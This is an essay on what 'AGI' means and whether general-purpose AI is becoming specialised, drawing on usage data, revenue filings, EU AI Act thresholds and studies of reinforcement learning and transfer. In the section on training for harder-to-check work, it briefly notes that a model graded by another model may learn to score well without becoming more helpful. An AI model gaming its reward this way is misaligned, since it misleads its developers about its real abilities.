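# Is General-Purpose AI Becoming More Specialised, and What Should "AGI" Mean?

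## What general, narrow and general-purpose mean in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are building it. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September 2026 press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A little earlier, he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The products these companies sell are often more specialised. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon Web Services conference that his next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe. At the same event, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services were promoting GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and fixes security holes in software, according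 to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

One question is whether general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many different uses, is becoming more specialised as developers train it for valuable work such as programming. Another is what "AGI" should mean. The two are related because training for valuable work can bring a system close to meeting one definition of AGI but leave it far from meeting another.

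### Breadth and skill

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage) were clumsy at nearly everything, but they would attempt a summary, a translation or a poem even though nobody had built them for those tasks. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses these examples to distinguish breadth, the variety of tasks a system can do, from skill, how well it does them. A narrow system has little breadth, however skilled it is, so a chess engine that beats every grandmaster is still narrow.

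A single average score doesn't show whether a system is general or narrow. Suppose one system scores 95 on a programming test and 20 on each of four other tests, while another scores 35 on all five. Both average 35. To judge whether a system is general, we have to look at its capability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task.

Breadth also comes in degrees, and even human intelligence is not fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel, two early advocates of AGI, call it "not all that general" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation, presumably because evolution equipped them for social life. For many other problems, people have to use slow methods such as written mathematics. Breadth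 is therefore always relative to some list of tasks, and the ranking of two systems could easily be reversed by switching from tasks drawn from paid jobs to tasks drawn from a psychology laboratory.

People now often conflate breadth with skill when they discuss AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. He thinks breadth is enough. By that definition, AGI was reached some years ago, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had already arrived.

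### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He worried that a country whose factories and armies ran without people could rearm so fast that its rivals would feel pressed to strike first. He used the term for the machines that could replace those people. He described them as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" where a human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. He added that they need not be conscious or have any ability that their job does not require. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

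Gubrud defines AGI by the work it can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes this easy to miss because it quotes him without the words "industrial or military".

The name was independently coined a second time in about 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of projects that aimed at broad, human-level machine intelligence. Their working title was "Real AI". In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel says he dropped it as too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded DeepMind and, with Marcus Hutter, proposed a formal measure of intelligence.

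In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using "strong AI", a term the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting name for a program like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though Goertzel admits that no real system will ever be totally general. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) places the coining of the term in the mid-twentieth century, but although the goal dates from about then, the phrase came later.

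In the opening chapter of their edited volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel complained that nearly the whole field worked on "narrow AI", such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. Researchers justified this by assuming that solutions to small problems would add up to a mind. The two editors doubted this because they thought the best way to build one mental ability in isolation was often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They also thought the field had become embarrassed by its original goal, as if building a general intelligence were like building a perpetual motion machine. The embarrassment seems to have been real, since at the first AGI workshop, in 2006, Goertzel met researchers who had been pursuing such projects for some time but had kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

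The book used "AGI" in a slightly different sense from Gubrud. Its systems were to understand and control themselves to some degree, and "to learn to solve new problems" that they did not know about when they were created. Pennachin and Goertzel even wrote of a program with its own worries and feelings. Gubrud asked only whether the machine could take over a person's job. So for as long as the term has existed, there has been disagreement about whether AGI means being able to do the work or being able to learn.

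### How developers make and test a frontier model

Today's broad systems come from training on one task that looks narrow, predicting the next piece of text. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random starting values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, including books, websites and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have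 reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Developers don't set out to teach the model chemistry or French at this stage, but a model that has learned some chemistry will predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that hasn't. Training a model to predict well therefore pushes it to learn whatever the text is about. For this reason, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task. He thinks a system that masters language will gain much wider abilities. People who lose their language to brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess, which gives some reason for caution. He answers that language models are built differently and have no clean division between language and reasoning. That is a claim about how the models work internally, and their fluent writing is not enough to settle it.

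After pre-training, the model continues text, which is not always useful. If asked a question, it may well produce five more questions. In the second stage, the developer trains it further on chosen tasks. The model learns to imitate good example answers and to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. In a third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a task many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each result, and training makes the accepted kind of attempt more likely. The check might run a computer program to see whether it works, or compare a number with the known solution. This practice often takes place in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace, program or problem set that scores what the model does.

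The difference between pre-training and further training matters for specialisation. Pre-training uses almost anything people have written down. For further training, someone has to choose the tasks, and software is much easier to check automatically than a funeral speech.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, to find out what the finished model can do. If the questions or answers have got into the training data, a high score may reflect memory. Developers also use the results to guide their work, which gives them a reason to improve whatever the test happens to measure. Science News reports that OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the questions in a very hard mathematics benchmark, which OpenAI had helped to fund and whose test data it could access while developing the model. This does not show that o3 had memorised anything, but the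 score alone could not rule it out. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and outside auditors. They also want several task formats for each ability, because a quirk of format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability.

Tests also always measure a model together with its harness, the software that controls which tools it can use, what it can remember and what it gets to see. Giving the same model web search and a place to run code can change its score a great deal without changing its parameters. Burnell and colleagues compare treating this as a change in the model's ability to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose the parts, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users get the whole system anyway.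 This seems right for predicting what a product will do, but it makes breadth harder to interpret, since a broad model can use narrow tools where it is weak, and the result is then partly due to the harness.

### General-purpose AI as a legal category

In European law, "general-purpose AI" means something much more modest than AGI, although the terms sound alike. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 3(63), which Open Future (2025) reproduces in full, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. The definition requires some skill but does not compare the model's performance with a human's, and many models that nobody would call AGI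 meet it.

The Act leaves "significant generality" undefined. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, considered a precise definition impossible, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. It gave indicative criteria instead. Under its *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more computation than that and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

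Training computation is an unreliable sign of breadth because the usual way of estimating it depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, but not on what the data are about. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens. A model could use the same number of operations to train only on recorded speech, and learn only to transcribe it.

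The Commission knows this, so it treats its figure as only an indication. Models that only transcribe speech or sharpen images fall outside the category even above the threshold, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and a model below the threshold can fall inside if it is broad enough. The requirement about language, images and video helps address the same weakness because it takes some account of what the model does. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, since the Commission raised it tenfold from the 10^22 in the draft guidelines without any change in how general the models were.

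The Act also uses computation as a proxy for skill. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider takes on further duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. This threshold is a hundred times higher than the one for breadth. Computation is probably a better proxy for skill than for breadth, since models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, though better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given level of skill.

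The Commission also uses a computation threshold for companies that adapt somebody else's model. Such a company becomes a provider in its own right only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. It could use a fifth as much computation as the original to turn a general model into one specialised in contract law without becoming a provider, because the rule depends on how much training the company added, regardless of whether that training made the model broader or narrower.

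## What it would mean for general-purpose AI to become specialised

A company that retrains a general model on contract law has specialised that model. The claim that general-purpose AI as a whole is becoming more specialised is less clear, because people use it to mean at least four different things, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

### Four claims that people run together

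Some people who say general-purpose AI is becoming specialised mean that developers now put more of their training effort into a few kinds of task, such as programming. To check this, we would need to know how much computation and expert labour each developer devotes to each field. Developers publish little about that, so outsiders mostly have to infer it.

Others mean that models' abilities are becoming more uneven across fields. Researchers could check this by giving successive models the same wide set of tests and seeing whether the gap between their best and worst fields grows. The gap can grow without any ability getting worse. If a model scores 50 on programming and 50 on essay writing, and its successor scores 90 and 55, the successor is more uneven but better at both. If the successor scored 45 on essays, it would have lost some ability. A widening gap is not enough evidence that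 models are losing ability in this way.

The phrase can also refer to products. A company might stop selling one model for everything and instead sell one to programmers and another to biologists. Its product list would be some evidence of this, but we would also need to know which model each product uses, because a company can sell the same model under two names.

Finally, some people mean that customers' use of general models, or their spending on them, is becoming concentrated on a few purposes. Evidence of this would be in usage logs and company accounts.

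One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose a model can tutor children, translate novels and draft wills as well as it writes software, but nine in ten of its customers are programmers. Its use is concentrated in programming even though its abilities are broad. If translators replaced the programmers, the usage figures would change completely, but the model would be the same. A developer could also devote most of a model's training to programming and still make it better at translation, if what it learns from programming carries over.

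Product labels can also mislead. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude models write, test and correct software. Anthropic studied how researchers use its products and found that data analysis made up 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Analysing data this way usually involves writing code, but the researchers want a scientific result, so it would be odd to count all of this as software development.

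### The argument for narrowing

One argument leads from concentrated income to concentrated training, and from there to uneven abilities. Commentators seldom set it out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers earn most of their income from a few uses, above all programming.
2. Models improve mainly at the kinds of task that developers train them for, so developers have to buy improvement task by task.
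3. Developers invest in training where customers pay.
4. Therefore, models get better at the uses that pay, and their other abilities fall behind.

If the premises are true, the gap between the abilities people pay for and the rest should grow. The rest would decline only if training on programming also damaged them. The blogger benn suspects something like this has happened to Claude. In *The frontier fails the Turing test*, he finds that recent versions write in a dense, authoritative jargon that he often cannot understand. One of his theories is that Anthropic has concentrated on making Claude a good software engineer, and that Claude has lost some of its ability to talk to people in the process. He also considers that the models may have grown too large to stay coherent and, without really believing it, that the prose is too clever for us. He has no test that would distinguish these theories.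 A change in tone could also come from how Anthropic trains Claude's style, with no connection to programming.

A milder view, that one ability has kept improving while others have stayed about the same, fits the argument better. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this view in September 2025 in Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*. He wrote that models' conversation had been "good enough" since GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and that their prose had levelled off. Programming was the one field in which he had seen steady improvement for years.

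All three premises are empirical. The most important is probably the claim that developers must pay for improvement one task at a time. If training on programming also makes a model better at law, developers can focus on the most profitable tasks and still produce broad models. We can't learn whether this happens from usage figures or financial accounts, because it depends on how training works.

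The claim that developers invest where customers pay is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic's early focus on training for programming helped it attract business customers (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), but the company also wants good programming models for its own use, because it uses Claude to build the next Claude. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. It also reports that, at the prices customers pay, Anthropic's own use of Claude had been worth more each month since April than its payroll, excluding pay in shares. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).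 A company with that plan would train heavily for programming even if most of its customers wanted something else.

Income can also push a developer towards breadth. In Interconnects, Lambert describes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, as mainly an attempt to balance the company's books while serving close to a billion people through ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI's finances tied it to supporting ChatGPT, while Anthropic had already committed fully to code. So the two companies may go in different directions even if both follow their customers.

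### What people use the models for

The remaining premise is about income. Usage data comes first because there is far more of it than revenue data, although usage is only a rough guide to revenue.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed regular series, the Anthropic Economic Index. Automated classifiers match samples of real conversations to entries in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, and its API, the interface through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly programming, accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai.

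That share has been fairly steady. Anthropic put coding at roughly a third of worldwide use in its September 2025 edition. *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work*, a blog post by zenvanriel, gives 34% for Claude.ai and 46% for the API in the January 2026 edition. In the latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computer and mathematical occupations again account for roughly 30% of use. Only 4% of American workers have such jobs, so Claude's use is very concentrated compared with the economy, but the concentration has not clearly grown over these editions.

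The June edition also contains a much lower figure, from a new Anthropic classifier that labels the main thing Claude produces in each conversation. Code and other technical work came to only about a sixth. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. This count covers only chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, and leaves out Claude Code, where a great deal of the programming happens. It also sorts by output, so when Claude explains why a program crashed, the classifier presumably records an explanation. Someone could therefore quote Anthropic's data accurately to argue either that Claude is a programming tool, using the 46%, or that it isn't, using the sixth.

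The trend has a similar problem. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, but Anthropic attributes part of this apparent diversification to programmers moving from the website to Claude Code, whose traffic it counts under the API. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, which the classifiers label as distinct tasks, so the same work looks more varied after the move. Citing the same edition, PPC Land reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. The 18% fall is hard to reconcile with a website share that stayed near a third throughout, so it seems safer to rely only on the direction.

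Comparisons between countries hint at where use is heading. In the September 2025 edition, coding made up more than half of use in India, and Anthropic found that countries with more users per head used Claude for a wider range of things, including education and science. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that software-related occupations later accounted for 45.2% of Indian use, and that India ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. One explanation is that programmers adopt these tools first and other people follow, in which case use would become less concentrated in coding as adoption spreads. But countries with more users per head are also richer and have different industries, which could produce the same pattern without any change over time.

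OpenAI's customers use AI very differently. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about a million conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, while nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. The sample covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it left out business accounts and the API, which many programming tools use.

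Each company sees only its own customers, so if a programmer uses Claude for work and ChatGPT for recipes, the programming appears in one dataset and the cooking in the other. The two shares can't simply be averaged, because ChatGPT has far more users and because one study counts messages while the other counts conversations matched to occupations. There is no public figure for programming's share of all general-purpose AI use.

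Conversation counts also don't show how much work each conversation involves. Among work conversations in the June sample, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median. One app therefore used as many tokens as some fifteen explanations. Because developers charge businesses by the token, a use with a modest share of conversations can account for a large share of what businesses pay.

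### Where the money comes from

The best 2026 revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), which draws on the notes to the accounts, $13.06 billion of this, or about 80%, came from customers who pay by usage, and the other 20% came from subscriptions.

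This split is by method of payment. A law firm that pays by the token to review contracts is in the 80%, along with every software company, while a programmer with a monthly subscription is in the 20%. The prospectus describes customers as using Claude for coding, research, analysis and other complex work, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). None of the published figures divides the revenue among those uses.

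Spending data give some indirect clues. In the third quarter of 2026, people with a Claude Enterprise account who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. These figures show that the heaviest spenders on the plan include many users of the programming product. But they compare the top of one group with the average of the other, so they don't show that an ordinary programmer spends 20 times as much as an ordinary office worker.

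Another clue is Claude Code's sales, which Anthropic said in December 2025 had reached an annual rate of $1 billion the month before. In February 2026 it put the rate at $2.5 billion. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in very roughly an eighth of it. Many programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, and those companies pay Anthropic through the API, so the true share for programming must be higher, though we can only guess by how much.

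Anthropic's income is concentrated in a small share of its customers. Sacra, an investment research company, calculates that about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers, which Anthropic has not named, accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But this does not mean that the income comes from few uses, because a large customer may put Claude to hundreds of uses or resell it to thousands of other firms.

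On this evidence, the premise that income comes from a few uses is probably true of Anthropic in a weak form. Programming is its largest use and very likely its largest source of income. Whether programming brings in most of its income is unknown, and the premise is unproven for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's consumer business, for example, seems to depend on a very wide range of everyday requests.

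### Products for particular fields

A company can make an AI product for one field in several ways. One is to build a narrow system from the start, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and was never general-purpose. Such systems existed before ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence that general models are becoming narrower.

A company can also take a general model and train it further. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, a general model that anyone can download. According to benn, Cursor then trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning in conditions that closely imitated its own product. The startup Engram has raised $98 million to help other companies do something similar, and the legal AI company Harvey is using Engram to develop models that absorb the knowledge of an entire law firm. Benn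 calls the results "general, ish". These are probably the clearest cases of general models becoming specialised, although the original model remains available and as broad as before.

The change can also be slight. In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. Its test scores were only a little better than the general model's, according to Lambert in Interconnects. The main difference was that it answered small requests quickly and kept working on large ones, for more than seven hours at a time in OpenAI's tests. Lambert's explanation is that OpenAI needed to shift the model only slightly, from answering questions to breaking down long jobs.

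Other products put a new harness around a general model. Anthropic sells Claude Code, Cowork and Claude Science as applications built on its Claude Platform, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and customers can also use the same models directly. The harness matters a good deal. Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, Sonnet, and found that Claude Code users left more decisions to Claude than chat and Cowork users did, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Lambert noticed large differences in quality between Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, even when all three ran on the same version of Sonnet. A user who tried only one of these products could easily mistake a good harness for a specialised model.

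Lastly, a company may sell one model with different permissions, so that approved security researchers get answers that the model refuses to give everyone else. This makes cybersecurity products such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber hard to classify from the outside. If OpenAI retrained GPT-6 to find security holes, GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model. If OpenAI only removed refusals, the general model already had the same abilities, and only the permission to use them is specialised.

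Despite these variants, the leading developers still sell flagship models for every purpose. Anthropic divides its models into four tiers, Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, none of which is specific to a field. Claude powers the company's chatbot, its programming product, Claude Code, and its office product, Cowork. Programmers get the stronger models more often, since Opus handles 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, but all three products use the same Opus. Anthropic is also moving towards fewer separate products. Rijo reports that in September 2026 it began merging Cowork with the Claude.ai chat product, so that people could go from a simple question to a long piece of office work in one conversation.

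General models have also done very well in specialised contests. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had outscored every human team at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming competition for universities. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental reasoning model solved the last and hardest. An OpenAI researcher said these were general-purpose models and the company hadn't trained any of them specifically for the competition. The result shows that OpenAI didn't need a separate contest model to win. It doesn't show that a model can excel at programming without concentrated training in it, because these models had probably practised on many other programming problems.

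Lambert gives another reason why a specialised product need not mean a narrower model. A model that can write and run programs can do much of what a person does at a computer, so he expects people to use "coding" agents for far more than code. He had already given one all his articles and interviews, about 400,000 tokens, and used it as an editorial assistant to find things he had written. If he is right, programming is an unusually broad skill to specialise in, though it only covers work that can be done by running software over files. That includes searching an archive but mostly excludes judging whether an essay is good.

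## What developers train for and how far the training carries over

Training a model on some tasks can improve it on tasks it did not practise, an effect called transfer. Whether a model trained mostly for programming becomes broad depends on transfer, and how much to expect depends partly on what the training rewards.

### One coding task, step by step

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in unusual detail. They work for Surge AI, which supplies training data, and they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. In a typical task, the model gets the files of a real program and a written request to change it, but is never shown the tests used to grade the change.

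Suppose twelve hidden tests check the new feature, and a hundred others check that existing features still work. The model makes eight attempts. In each one it reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops, and then software runs all the tests. Each attempt's reward is the share of the twelve new tests that pass, or zero if any old test fails.

Suppose one attempt passes all twelve new tests and breaks nothing, so it gets a reward of 1. Two attempts pass nine tests (0.75), two pass six (0.5) and two pass three (0.25). The last attempt passes all twelve but breaks one old test, so it gets 0. The training program then compares each attempt with its group by subtracting the average reward, 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.31. The perfect attempt gets a score of about +1.6, the one that broke an old test gets about −1.6, and the two that passed six tests get zero.

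Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters so that whatever the model wrote in attempts with positive scores becomes slightly more likely, and whatever it wrote in attempts with negative scores becomes less likely. A cap keeps each update small. Each score applies to a whole attempt rather than to individual lines of code, so the update also reinforces any pointless steps in a successful attempt. Over thousands of attempts, however, useful habits are reinforced more because they appear more often in high-scoring attempts.

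The method works only if some attempts score higher than others. If the reward were pass or fail, a model that solves a task one time in ten would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time and would learn nothing from them. Partial credit avoids this problem. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty also helps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, removed the coding tasks that its model always solved or never solved.

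### Why this favours work that is cheap to check

The Surge run needed nearly 14,000 graded attempts. Software tests can grade code automatically, but if each attempt had been a contract that took a lawyer half an hour to mark, the marking would have taken about 7,000 hours.

Programming also offers a huge supply of free material for building training tasks. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, built more than 100,000 coding tasks for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, largely from problems that programmers had reported on the website GitHub. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), an automated system tried to turn copies of the programs into working practice environments and succeeded 70% of the time. Doing this with a bank's internal systems would be much harder. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that simulated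 workplaces are costly to build and may not be feasible in proprietary domains.

Even coding rewards are only comparatively easy to produce. For each attempt at a long coding task, the *Rufus-Air* developers had to start an isolated computer, let the model make tens or hundreds of tool calls, and then run a suite of tests. They trained on about 4,000 such tasks and left some 10,000 more unused. The tests are also fallible. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests and a correct one can fail over a formatting problem, which makes code a noisier source of rewards than mathematics.

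Developers can also train models on work that is harder to check. Xiaomi had a second language model grade helpfulness against a detailed list of criteria. This can make more kinds of work checkable, but the reward then depends on the second model's grading, and the model in training may learn to score well without becoming more helpful.

### What task suppliers provide

Surge based 1,000 tasks on existing programs. For each, an expert wrote a new request with requirements that software could grade one at a time, hidden tests for those requirements, and a solution that passes the tests. For about half of these tasks, the expert also wrote hidden tests to check that the program's existing behaviour still worked. In another 700 tasks, the model must produce a finished product in a working computer environment, and a program written by an expert inspects the product.

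Surge also makes tasks for office work. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, describe a collection of 403 tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web research and file management. People in many occupations do this kind of work, so the collection isn't aimed at any one profession. In one task, the model has to plan a student's courses without breaking a rule about course levels. Here too, a program grades the work by checking the final files and records against several criteria.

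Ritchie and colleagues say such tasks are expensive to write and train on. A successful attempt at an office task usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the model makes eight attempts at each task.

Xiaomi's report gives a rare breakdown of one developer's multi-step training tasks: 120,000 for coding, 150,000 for searching the web and 50,000 for other uses of tools. Xiaomi promotes the model for software engineering, but coding made up only 37.5% of these tasks, less than search. Xiaomi also trained the model separately on mathematics and general reasoning. The task counts don't measure how much computing power each group used.

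### Piecemeal progress or a general skill

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, thinks models now improve mostly through this sort of deliberate work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he argues that the first language models got their breadth from the public web, and that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model good at a niche in healthcare or an obscure programming language, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, clean it and remove duplicates. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People generalise much further from much less practice. Ng suggests they may do so by learning continuously from feedback, but says nobody fully understands how they do it.

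He expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress, helped by the "limited degree" to which models generalise. His argument is about how much of the progress comes from each, and he bases it on his knowledge of how developers work, not on measurements of transfer.

In September 2025, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that coding was "arguably the last tractable, general domain of continued progress" that most people can use. He argued that few people gain directly from better theoretical mathematics, and that models' ability to do new science was still too unproven to serve as a target.

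The wide use Lambert expects for coding agents doesn't depend on their training carrying over to other fields, because so much other software responds to commands and scripts. A model that writes good programs can calculate a tax bill by writing one, but it still has to know the tax rules, which practice at programming may not have taught it. Lambert's forecast is also closer to Ng's than it first looks. He expects AI companies to reuse their coding "playbook" many times as they teach models harder tasks, which sounds rather like having to improve them one field at a time.

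Developers such as Anthropic also train for coding because it speeds up their own research. Lambert was already using coding agents to write small scripts and tools for his work training models. Ritchie and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review 206 records of other models' work to find where the failures began. If such help also makes it cheaper to build practice environments for law or medicine, coding skill could broaden what later models can do, even without transferring directly to those fields.

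### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The most informative experiments train one model in a single field and test it in other fields before and after. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, using only mathematics problems and rewarding correct answers. They trained another copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

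| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

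The copy trained by imitation and the copy trained by reinforcement learning both learned mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities and reinforcement learning didn't. This is probably because reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to produce things it already writes, while imitation pushes it towards somebody else's text. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices and internal activity much less than imitation did. They also tested more than 20 models that other groups had tuned for reasoning. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

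The gains in the last column are probably somewhat overstated, because a model fresh from pre-training can often produce the right answer but not in the form the test expects. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), an untuned model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Imitation training on different material raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit reinforcement learning with a good deal of improvement that came from learning the format.

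Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They took 18 open models that other groups had trained and compared each with the version it was trained from, using 16 tests that included law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. The results varied widely. Twelve of the 18 did worse outside their own fields, three of them by more than 20 points, while one improved by 24 points. Eight did worse even in the fields they were trained on, so some may just have been poor models or a bad match for the tests.

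Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 questions requiring knowledge of other subjects. Mathematics training also improved coding. But neither mathematics nor coding training improved results on the group of tests covering law, finance and medicine, and coding training made those results significantly worse. The gap between trained and untrained fields widened as mathematics training went on, then levelled off. With a different base model of 3 billion parameters, mathematics training raised scores outside mathematics by 1.4 points, so losses aren't inevitable.

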